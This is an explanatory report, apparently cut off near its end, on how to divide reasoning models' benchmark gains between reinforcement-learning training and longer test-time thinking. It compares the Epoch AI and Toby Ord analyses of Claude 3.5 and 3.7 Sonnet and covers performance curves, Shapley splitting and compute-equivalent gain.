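# Separating better reasoning from longer thinking in the gains of reasoning models

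## What the two contributions are and how a gain can be divided

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it answers a question. Since late 2024, such models have scored far higher than earlier language models on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Developers gave these models a new kind of training, and at the same time the models began to do much more computation on every question. It is hard to establish how much each change contributed, because some of the necessary measurements do not exist and the existing ones are consistent with more than one way of dividing the gain.

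### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so an answer of 1,000 tokens runs to roughly 750 words. Every token costs the model a broadly similar amount of calculation, and researchers therefore count tokens when they want to know how much computation an answer took. (The count misleads when two models differ in size, since a token from a large model costs more than a token from a small one.)

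Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which developers then refine in post-training. People who study reasoning models often use "base model" more loosely, for whichever model the reasoning training started from, even if it had already been through some post-training. This looser sense is the one that matters for dividing a gain.

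The post-training that makes a reasoning model is mainly reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a computer can check. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the model attempts a problem, and a program checks the final answer, using an algebra system for mathematics or a set of tests for code. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, the reward depended only on the final answer and its format, yet the model learned to write out steps, notice its mistakes and go back.

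This working is called the chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model first went through the riddle's lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

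Generating all this text takes computation at the time of use, which researchers call test-time compute or inference compute. According to *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025), reasoning models often write more than 5,000 tokens of working, while older models prompted to think step by step often write a few hundred. Users can also adjust how much computation a model uses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, each have five or six settings for reasoning effort, by Raschka's count.

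### The o1 announcement

OpenAI introduced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had two charts side by side, both with o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, on the vertical axis. One chart plotted accuracy against the compute spent on RL training and the other against the compute spent on thinking at test time. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and in both charts the points climbed in something close to a straight line. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* reads the test-time chart in the same way, as a constant gain for each constant multiple of compute. Doubling the compute, in other words, bought about the same number of points each time. (Whether the two lines have the same slope is a separate matter.)

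The best-known result from the announcement is that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting for these comparisons unless it stated otherwise, so the 62-point gain combines the effects of the new training and much longer thinking in unknown proportions.

The two charts may not fully separate the contributions. The test-time chart varies thinking while holding the model fixed, but the training chart may vary both, since models tend to write more as RL training proceeds and the chart gives no token counts. Accuracy and response length rose together during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, according to lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026). *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports the same pattern for competitive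 programming: from one training checkpoint to the next, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens the model wrote. The paper claims this only for its own set-up, but if the pattern holds more widely, a chart of accuracy against RL compute also partly plots accuracy against thinking time.

### The performance curve

Separating the two contributions requires expressing a model's score as a function of its thinking time. Let S(m, t) be the score of model m when it uses t tokens per task. For a fixed model, plotting S(m, t) against t gives that model's performance curve. In a 2026 conference talk (Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argued for reporting such curves, saying that a single benchmark number obscures trends in both capability and safety.

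There is more than one way to draw the curve. At the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let each model work on a task up to a very high limit, between 5 and 30 million tokens on their main benchmarks. For each attempt i they recorded the final credited score, s_i, and the token count κ_i at which the attempt first reached it. An attempt counts as zero before κ_i and as s_i from then on. With N attempts, the curve is the average:

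S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of s_i over all attempts with κ_i ≤ t

One set of long runs gives the whole curve this way, and the curve can never fall, because each attempt gets credit for its best submission. This rule is generous, and solve rates dropped on most of the benchmarks when McFadyen and colleagues scored attempts by their first or last submission instead.

The alternative is to run the model again at each effort setting. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, estimates ability separately for each pairing of a model with a thinking level, so "GPT-5 on low" and "GPT-5 on high" get their own estimates. The two methods may not produce the same curve, because a model on a low setting may approach a problem differently than it does in the first ten thousand tokens of a million-token run.

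A new model can improve on an old one by raising the curve, which means scoring higher for the same number of tokens. For instance, OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.5* that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on three coding evaluations while using fewer tokens. A developer can also move further along the same curve by using more tokens. On the AIME, the same o1 model went from 74% with one answer per problem to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000.

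Most new reasoning models do both, and the shape of the curve often seems to change as well, which makes the gain harder to divide. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The curves of the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened earlier, while the later models generally kept improving with extra tokens that barely helped the older ones.

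### Two orders of splitting a gain

Suppose old model A typically uses tA tokens and new model B typically uses a larger number, tB. The total gain is S(B, tB) − S(A, tA). We can divide this gain by changing the model and the token count one at a time, in either order.

Changing the model first gives:

- training's share: S(B, tA) − S(A, tA)
- thinking's share: S(B, tB) − S(B, tA)

Changing the thinking time first gives:

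- thinking's share: S(A, tB) − S(A, tA)
- training's share: S(B, tB) − S(A, tB)

On either route the two shares add up exactly to the total. They need not agree with each other. Take some invented scores:

| | Short thinking (tA) | Long thinking (tB) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 20 | 30 |
| New model B | 30 | 70 |

The total gain is 70 − 20 = 50 points. Changing the model first raises the score from 20 to 30, and lengthening the thinking then raises it to 70, which credits 10 points to training and 40 to thinking. Lengthening the thinking first also raises the score from 20 to 30, but changing the model then raises it to 70, which credits 10 points to thinking and 40 to training. Thinking therefore accounts for either 80% or 20% of the gain, depending on which change is made first.

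The disagreement has a definite size, which statisticians call the interaction:

S(B, tB) − S(B, tA) − S(A, tB) + S(A, tA) = 70 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 30

Better training and longer thinking each add 10 points on their own. The remaining 30 points appear only when both changes are made, so if the changes are added one at a time, those points are attributed to whichever comes second.

A standard solution is to average over the orders. Training gets (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 and thinking gets (40 + 10) / 2 = 25, which splits the interaction equally between them. This average is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1951 for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used it in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* to estimate how much of the improvement in image recognition came from better algorithms, more compute and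 more data. Their results also depended on the order, so they averaged over all six orders of the three factors. For the step from AlexNet (2012) to the later network ResNet-50, they attributed about 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute.

This kind of interaction arises whenever a score is the product of two factors. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, writes a model's score under a token limit as the share of attempts that finish in time multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. If RL training improves both factors, the change in the score includes the product of the two improvements. Yang assigns this term to finishing, but notes that it could equally go to correctness or be split evenly between the two. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also uses a score of this form, the share of answers a program can parse multiplied by the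 quality of those answers, and uses the Shapley average to split the gain.

The average is a fair convention, but it can mislead. A reader who learns that training contributed 25 of the 50 points may well suppose that the new model would gain 25 points without any extra thinking, when it would gain only 10. The two orders apply to different practical decisions. A customer who already has model B would gain 40 points by paying for long thinking, and a customer who already runs model A with long thinking would also gain 40 by switching to B. Reporting 10 points for training alone, 10 for longer thinking alone and 30 for the combination is more useful to both customers than a single percentage.

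The interaction's share of the gain also depends on the scale. It is 60% of the invented gain in percentage points and about 52% in log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

The interaction can also be negative. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a test in which GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored 52% with minimal thinking and 96% with a high setting, while the full-size GPT-5 scored about 97% however long it thought. If nano is A and GPT-5 is B, the total gain is 45 points. Changing the model first attributes all 45 to the model and none to thinking. Changing the thinking time first attributes 44 to thinking and 1 to the model. The interaction is −44 because either improvement alone nearly reaches the ceiling, leaving little for the other to add. (The two models differ in size as well as training, so this example illustrates the arithmetic but provides little evidence about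 RL.) The choice of order can therefore matter even more on an easy benchmark than on a hard one, and in the opposite direction.

### The score that is usually missing

All of this assumes that evaluators have measured all four scores, but they have usually measured only three. S(A, tA) and S(B, tB) are ordinary published results, and evaluators can measure S(B, tA) by turning down the new model's effort or cutting its thinking short. S(A, tB), the old model's score with the new model's thinking time, is harder to measure because an older model that finishes its answer after 300 tokens does not think longer when its limit is raised to 5,000.

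*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that cutting a model off early can easily produce a curve in which scores rise with thinking length, since a model that cannot finish its working will do badly. The harder test is whether extra thinking lifts the model above the score it gets when left to stop on its own.

Another way to use more tokens with an old model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. The Stanford slides cite Minerva, a Google mathematics model from before the reasoning era, whose score on a set of competition problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting, though the benefit levelled off before 100 samples. In the table at the end of the o1 announcement, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the AIME with single answers (a little below the 12% in the main text) and 13.4% with a vote among 64. A single answer from o1 scored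 74.4%. If a GPT-4o answer ran to a few hundred tokens, 64 of them would total roughly 20,000, which is at least in the range of a long chain of thought. On that very rough reading, extra compute alone added about 4 points to the old model's score, and the new training added about 61. But voting uses tokens inefficiently because no attempt can build on another, so the 13.4% is better treated as a lower bound on S(A, tB) than as an estimate of it.

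Some of the difficulty comes from what t means. If t is a token budget, which the model need not use up, then S(A, tB) exists for a model that stops early and equals S(A, tA). In the invented example, the 30 in the table becomes 20. Changing the thinking time first then attributes all 50 points to training and none to thinking, and the Shapley average moves from 25 each to 30 for training and 20 for thinking. If t is the number of tokens the model actually uses, S(A, tB) is undefined, and so is the average.

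Small budgets also cause problems. The models that Yang started from already produced long chains of thought, and at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens they finished only 12% to 65% of their physics derivations, depending on the model and the limit. An unfinished derivation scores zero, so a low score at a small t can mean that the model ran out of tokens rather than that it reasoned badly.

Because S(A, tB) is so hard to obtain, outsiders mostly have to change the model first, which credits any positive interaction entirely to thinking. This matters when interpreting published estimates. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses this order and credits most of the gain to thinking, while Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* finds a roughly even split on a different measure.

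### Three meanings of "smarter"

People who argue over whether training has made models smarter or only made them think longer do not always mean the same thing by "smarter".

Better reasoning most directly means a higher score at equal tokens. On a chart, this is the vertical distance between two performance curves. The model-first order measures that distance at tA.

A model can also reach the same score with fewer tokens, which is the horizontal distance. Where both curves are rising, the vertical and horizontal distances describe the same gap, but if the curves rise slowly, a small gain in score can look like a huge reduction in tokens. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds 20 points and the new model scores 10 points higher throughout, the old model needs about 3.2 times as many tokens to match it. If a tenfold increase adds 40 points, the same 10-point gap corresponds to only about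 1.8 times as many tokens.

The most demanding meaning is that the new model solves problems the old one could not solve at any budget. The relevant measure is the accuracy at which the curve levels off. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 19 models, found that accuracy rises with test-time compute and then saturates at a point that depends on how hard the task is for the model. Beyond that point, more thinking did not help with problems that were too hard.

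No one can test a model at every budget, so researchers use a rule to decide which tasks are within its reach. McFadyen and colleagues count a task if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts, which rules out a single lucky hit. They measure separately how many tokens a solution takes and how reliably the model finds one. Yang treats a problem as beyond the base model if the model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong. Both rules can miss tasks that a model could solve with more attempts or tokens. A model that would succeed once in fifty tries will usually fail all eight, and one that fails a task with 10 million tokens may solve it with 100 million. Reliability also affects the comparison, since two models with the same reach can have very different average scores if one solves a given task every time and the other solves it one time in five.

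A new model can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. If it has only learned to waste fewer words, it will score higher at equal tokens but won't solve any problems that the old model couldn't solve with more tokens. A model that has learned to keep a long argument coherent may score no higher at 1,000 tokens but much higher at 100,000.

### Paying once and paying every time

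The split matters mainly because it affects who pays and when. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, while someone pays for thinking at every use. A $100 million training run works out to 10 cents an answer over a billion answers, and 1 cent over ten billion. If thinking costs 10 cents an answer, that figure stays the same at any volume. Ord points out that heavy use therefore dilutes AI companies' training costs but not their inference costs.

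How a gain divides between the two contributions also affects who benefits. An improvement from training reaches everyone with access to the model, including users on the cheapest setting, while one that depends on long thinking reaches only those who can afford the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring both ends of the performance curve because the expensive end indicates what a well-funded actor could do with a model, and the cheap end what almost anyone could.

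The recurring cost falls over time, though. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year through better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces, even though much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required costlier models. At that rate, an answer that takes ten dollars of thinking today would cost one to two dollars a year from now.

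## Comparing a base model with its reasoning version

Testing a model before and after reasoning training, and counting the tokens each time, is the obvious way to learn what the training does. Outsiders can rarely do this with a leading commercial model, because companies seldom say which model they started from. One pair outsiders have studied is the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Two analyses of this pair used the same benchmark data from the research institute Epoch AI. One attributed the gain about equally to training and thinking, and the other attributed 63% to 92% of it to thinking, depending on the benchmark.

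### The Claude pair

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is convenient for this purpose because it is one model with two modes. In standard mode it answers like an ordinary language model. In extended thinking mode it first writes out its reasoning, up to a token limit that the user sets. Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train it to do this, according to the system card quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, describes the standard mode as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both analyses therefore treat the older model as the base model, although Anthropic has not confirmed this.

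Both also concentrate on the same three benchmarks. MATH level 5 consists of high-school competition problems, GPQA Diamond of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and OTIS Mock AIME of practice problems in the style of the AIME. The model page Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists these scores:

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
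| MATH level 5 | 57% | 91% | 34 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55% | 79% | 24 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 8% | 58% | 50 |

The models in both analyses are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranked first of the 94 models Epoch AI tracked when it came out, and now ranks 118th of 242. Both analyses are best read as findings about the first reasoning models, which had little RL training by later standards.

### Converting a score into pre-training compute

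Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published the earlier analysis in August 2025. They asked how many times as much pre-training compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score, a factor called the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). A CEG of 10 means that reasoning training, along with any extra thinking that came with it, raised the score as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would have.

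The method starts with a family of models that have had no reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Ho and Berg collected each model's benchmark score and an estimate of its pre-training compute, and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the points. The simplest such curve is a straight line once the score is in log-odds:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = a + b × log10(C)

Here S is the score as a fraction, C is the pre-training compute, and b sets how steeply scores rise with compute. The next step is to run the curve backwards. Given the reasoning model's score, the formula yields C*, the compute at which an ordinary model of that family would be expected to reach it. Dividing by the base model's actual compute gives the result:

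CEG = C* / C_base

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in training compute triples the odds of a right answer, and that a base model trained with 10^25 operations scores 50%. The curve then reaches 75% at 10^26 operations. If the reasoning version of this model scores 75%, C* is 10^26 and the CEG is 10. If it scores 63% with its thinking turned off, which the curve reaches at about 3 × 10^25 operations, the reasoning training alone has a CEG of about 3. Turning the thinking on multiplies this by about 3.3.

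The example also shows how sensitive the CEG is to the score and the slope. If the reasoning model scored 77% instead of 75%, its CEG would be about 13 instead of 10, which is a tolerable difference. Two points matter far more near the ceiling, where a score of 95% gives a CEG of about 480 and 97% gives about 1,460. With a shallower slope, where each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds by only 1.7, the original step from 50% to 75% would give a CEG of about 100.

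For GPT-4o and o1 at high effort, Ho and Berg estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of roughly 9 on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the estimate with o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, though they call the o3 pairing the most speculative because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. For the Claude pair, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. The gain is large for a training stage that, by their estimate, most likely added less than 20% to training compute. They think it plausible that, at least on these benchmarks, the gain exceeds that from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

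Ho and Berg also used Claude models to separate the gains from reasoning training and extended thinking. They had CEGs for three versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and one for the same model with thinking off. They divided the former by the latter to get the gain from thinking, and found that training and thinking contributed about equally. Because CEGs multiply, this means that the two factors are about equal. A total of 10, for example, would be about 3.2 from training times about 3.2 from thinking, and each is half of the total only on a logarithmic scale.

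### How much weight the tenfold figure can bear

Ho and Berg acknowledge that the CEG has no single value for a given model, since larger thinking budgets tended to give larger CEGs. It also varied between benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 64,000-token budget had a CEG four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The CEG was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH for the GPT models, but larger on MATH for the Claude models. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each curve is based on so few models.

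Another problem is that the newer models in a family tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute. A curve of their scores against compute includes the gains from both, so it rises too steeply. It therefore converts a given gain in score into too small a factor of compute, and Ho and Berg warn that they may have underestimated the CEG.

They could not make the estimate more reliable by adding more model families. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few usable data points for a curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek-V3, the natural base model for R1, had also been trained partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so it already had some of the reasoning model's abilities.

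The tenfold estimate may also depend on the size of the model. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI on software progress, Ho points out that a single efficiency factor assumes an innovation gives the same compute advantage at every scale, whereas some innovations give a larger advantage as compute grows. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, the Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as training compute rose thirtyfold. Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. If so, the tenfold estimate applies to models of roughly GPT-4o's class, and extending it to much smaller or larger ones would require new evidence.

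A reader can also mistake the figure for a gain from training alone. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes it as the extra training compute that a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning one. This is the correct definition of the CEG, but by Epoch AI's own breakdown, about half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) disappears when the user turns thinking off.

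Across the pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's collection, about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the rest rose by more than 5 percentage points. The benchmarks without improvement included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, and a creative writing test. Ho and Berg suspect that developers find it easier to train on tasks with checkable answers, though they add that reasoning models also did well on some open-ended and visual benchmarks. They also note a selection effect, since benchmark designers favour the closed, checkable questions on which reasoning models are strongest.

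### Fitting a line through the token counts

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off has better training than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also writes more. By Ho and Berg's count, it produced two to three times as many tokens as the older model, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. They mentioned this as a reason for caution, and Ord included it in the calculation in October 2025.

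Ord plotted score against the number of output tokens, with the tokens on a logarithmic axis. The points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from its shortest answers to its longest, fell close to a straight line:

S(B, t) ≈ c + d × log10(t)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's point lay a little below this line. Ord calls this vertical gap the RL boost, meaning the difference between the old model's score and the score the new model would get with the same number of tokens. The rest of the gain, up to the new model's best score, counts as the effect of longer thinking.

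| Benchmark | Training | Longer thinking | Thinking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer thinking required up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH level 5 and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond. Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reports that on Mock AIME a hundredfold increase in tokens corresponds to a rise from 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase is worth about 44 points, almost exactly the amount in the table. The paper also notes that these first reasoning models had so little RL that their total training cost was perhaps 1.01 times that of the base model, while each answer at full strength cost 30 times as much.

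This comparison is weakest at the left-hand end of the line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes at least twice as much as its predecessor in every mode, so its score at the predecessor's token count comes from extending the line past the last measured point. A straight extension may be inaccurate. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which also have thinking and non-thinking modes, under equal token limits. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K and on MATH-500, the non-thinking mode did as well or better at every limit up to 2,048 tokens. In thinking mode, the reasoning often used up the limit before the model could give its answer. A model's score at short lengths can therefore depend heavily on its mode, and a single line through points from both modes may describe neither of them well.

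The possible error is limited, though. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores no higher with shorter answers than with its usual standard-mode answers, its score at the old model's length can't exceed its standard-mode score. On Ord's line for Mock AIME, that score is roughly 21% to 26%, depending on whether standard mode uses two or three times as many tokens as the old model. At equal tokens, training could then have contributed at most 13 to 18 of the 49 points gained. Longer thinking would still account for at least 63% of the gain.

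The right-hand end may also be less straight than it looks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of more than 42 benchmarks, quadrupling Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens raised its score by only one point, from 138 in Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16k thinking)* (2025) to 139 in Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)* (2025). Additional thinking may have been becoming less useful, or the model may just have seldom used the extra tokens.

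### Why the two splits differ

Both analyses use the same models and much the same test results, so the difference between "half" and "mostly" must come from the arithmetic. Most of it comes from how they treat the new model's extra tokens in standard mode. Ho and Berg compare the old model with the new one in standard mode and attribute the difference to reasoning training. Ord subtracts the part that the longer answers would explain. On Mock AIME, where a tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 points, writing two to three times as much adds 9 to 14 points, considerably more than the 4 points that Ord attributes to training.

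The scale of measurement also plays a part. Ord counts percentage points, while Ho and Berg count factors of compute. Their sigmoid links the two. If it runs from 0% to 100%, as in the formula above, then the logarithm of a CEG is just the difference in log-odds divided by the slope b:

log10(CEG) = [log-odds of S(B) − log-odds of S(A)] / b

Expressing one CEG as a share of another on the logarithmic scale cancels b. The split between training and thinking therefore depends only on the scores of the old model, the new model with thinking off, and the new model with thinking on, so it doesn't require an estimate of training compute. This makes Epoch AI's even split more robust than its tenfold total, which depends entirely on b.

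It also lets us roughly reconstruct training's share of the gain. The table shows this share first as Ord counts it, then with standard mode treated as pure training, and finally with standard mode treated the same way but the gain measured in log-odds. The last two rows are approximate because they take Claude 3.7 Sonnet's standard-mode scores from Ord's lines (21% to 26% on Mock AIME, and 69% to 72% on MATH level 5).

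| How training's share is counted | OTIS Mock AIME | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tokens, percentage points | 8% | 18% |
| Standard mode as training, percentage points | 27–37% | 34–44% |
| Standard mode as training, log-odds | 41–52% | 25–33% |

On Mock AIME, the changes to the scale and the token count together raise training's share from Ord's 8% to about half, which is Epoch AI's result. On MATH level 5, the share does not get that high. The change of scale lowers it there because the new model finishes at 91%, where log-odds make gains look larger. The token count has the larger effect and raises training's share on both benchmarks.

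Both analyses change the model first and lengthen the thinking second, but Ho and Berg take a bigger first step. That step includes some of the benefit that requires both the new training and more tokens, so they attribute that part to training. Ord attributes all of this joint benefit to longer thinking.

Ord's correction is clearly right if the question is how much better the model reasons with the same number of tokens, because a mode that writes two or three times as much does not hold that number fixed. Ho and Berg's first step is still useful in practice because it measures how much a user gains by switching models and leaving extended thinking off, though the user's bill for output tokens will double or triple.

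### How far Ord's conclusion holds

A straight line can't be right everywhere, since scores stop at 0% and 100%. Ord acknowledges this, particularly for Mock AIME, where the old model starts at 8%, but reports that the training boost was still well below the thinking boost with every sigmoid tried. A rough check using the figures above supports this. On Mock AIME, a sigmoid drawn through the new model's estimated standard-mode score and its best score, then extended down to the old model's token count, gives 15% or 16% instead of the straight line's 12%. Training's contribution rises from 4 points to 7 or 8, and thinking's share of the gain falls from 92% to about 85%, or a little over 70% when measured in log-odds. On MATH level 5, the same procedure puts the curve at most 3 points above the old model, so thinking accounts for more than 90% of the gain.

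It does not survive a change of order nearly as well. Lengthening the thinking first would require Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score with 30 times its usual number of tokens, and there is no such measurement for this pair. The unknown can at least be given a name. Let T be the total gain, r the gain from training at equal tokens, and g the points the old model would gain from the longer thinking. In Ord's order, thinking gets T − r. In the other order it gets g. The average of the two is:

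thinking's average share = (T − r + g) / 2

This is more than half of T exactly when g exceeds r. So if we split the interaction evenly, longer thinking accounts for most of the gain only if it would have raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by more than 6 points on MATH level 5, 9 on GPQA Diamond and 4 on Mock AIME. If the extra tokens would not have helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet at all, thinking's average share would be 41%, 31% and 46% on the three benchmarks, and its share in the reversed order would be zero.

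The nearest evidence about g comes from GPT-4o. Soon after OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, researchers at Epoch AI tried to raise GPT-4o to its level on GPQA by having it write far more. The Decoder reported that they had the model revise its answers or took a majority vote over many attempts. Both methods helped slightly, but even at a million tokens GPT-4o remained well short of o1-preview. The researchers extrapolated that it would still be more than 10 points behind with $1,000 of output tokens. They attributed the rest of the gap to reinforcement learning and better search methods, but said better training data might also have contributed. For this pair of models, then, changing the thinking first leaves a large part of the gain to training.

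The mathematics results are more favourable to thinking. GPT-4o gained about 4 points from voting, which is right at the threshold for Mock AIME, and Minerva gained nearly 17, far above the 6 needed on MATH level 5. These gains are lower bounds from different models, so they are only a guide. They suggest that if the interaction is split evenly, thinking would probably keep its majority on MATH level 5, would be near half on Mock AIME, and would lose its majority on GPQA Diamond.

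Ord's claim is easier to defend as a claim that most of the gain is available only with long chains of thought. This is true whichever we count first, the training or the longer thinking. On these benchmarks, the new model B scores close to the old model A when limited to A's token budget, so S(B, tA) is close to S(A, tA). This doesn't show that the training did little, because without it the extra tokens might have produced hardly any gain. Ord writes that the training taught the model to make productive use of chains up to 30 times as long, and does not say that the old model would have done nearly as well if it had thought for longer.

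Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's work, accepts most of this argument, including that the gains from RL come largely through longer chains of thought. It adds that RL has made some tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of test-time compute, including many that the evaluation group METR uses. Its main objection concerns how long the costs last. Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, so the thirtyfold multiplier partly reflects how wordy one early model was.

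### Later and more controlled pairs

Ord suggested repeating the analysis with other companies' models, and scores for some other pairs are public. In the table published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, o1 scores 12.5 index points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in November 2025, scores 4.7 points higher than the July 2025 version of Kimi K2. The margins of error are wide, and the two intervals for the Claude pair overlap. Each gap also combines any gain from better reasoning with any gain from longer thinking. Separating the two would require the newer model's score at the older model's token count.

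Comparing a model with its thinking switched on and off, as *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) does with Qwen3, isolates the effect of thinking. But it can't show what the training contributed, because both modes share the same training.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, avoided the uncertainty about base models by making their own pairs of models. They had a large Qwen3 model answer the same prompts twice, once with reasoning switched off and once with it on. They then trained small Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other. The two models in each pair differed only in whether the answers they learned from included written-out reasoning. Because the small models learned by imitation rather than RL, the study is better evidence about the value of long reasoning than about the training method that produced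 o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

At equal size, the reasoning students scored higher in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.7% with reasoning and 53.6% without. But the reasoning students' answers were also about 7 to 15 times as long. When Boizard and colleagues matched the models by the computation used for each answer, a larger model that answered directly usually did as well or better. Reasoning was worth the extra computation only on open-ended tasks, and only in models of about 7 billion parameters or more. This agrees with Ord's reading in one respect, since much of the apparent improvement at equal size comes from using more computation on every answer. But Boizard and colleagues compare reasoning with using a bigger model, while Ord compares it with shorter answers from the same model, so the two sets of percentages are not interchangeable.

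The experiment also tests the idea behind the CEG, using model size instead of compute. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning student with 3 billion parameters (55.4%) beat a direct-answer student with 14 billion (53.6%), so reasoning was worth nearly a fivefold increase in size. On general multiple-choice questions, the 3-billion reasoning student scored 75.6%, between the direct-answer students with 3 billion (72.0%) and 7 billion (79.1%), so reasoning was worth less than a 2.3-fold increase. At 0.5 billion parameters, reasoning lowered the multiple-choice score by 6 points. These results fit Ho's suspicion that the benefit depends on scale, and they cast doubt on a single equivalence factor for reasoning, even within one family of models.

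One variant of the experiment by Boizard and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of training. They shuffled the two kinds of answer together, with reasoning making up 25% to 50% of the examples, and the student models improved substantially on mathematics while their answers stayed short. Learning from worked reasoning had helped the models even when they wrote little of it out. Ord's method could only estimate this kind of gain for Claude by extrapolation.

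## Changing the thinking time of a single model

Much of the uncertainty about the Claude pair came from not knowing the new model's score when it thinks for no longer than the old one. Researchers can try to measure that score by having the new model, with its weights unchanged, think for different lengths of time on the same questions. The experiment gives S(B, tB) − S(B, tA), the part of the gain that comes from longer thinking when we change the model first, but not S(A, tB), the old model's score with long thinking.

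Different ways of changing how long a model thinks can give it very different scores at the same number of tokens.

### Long answers and hard questions

It is tempting to skip the experiment, let a model answer freely, and compare its short answers with its long ones. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, include such a comparison for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 560 mathematics problems:

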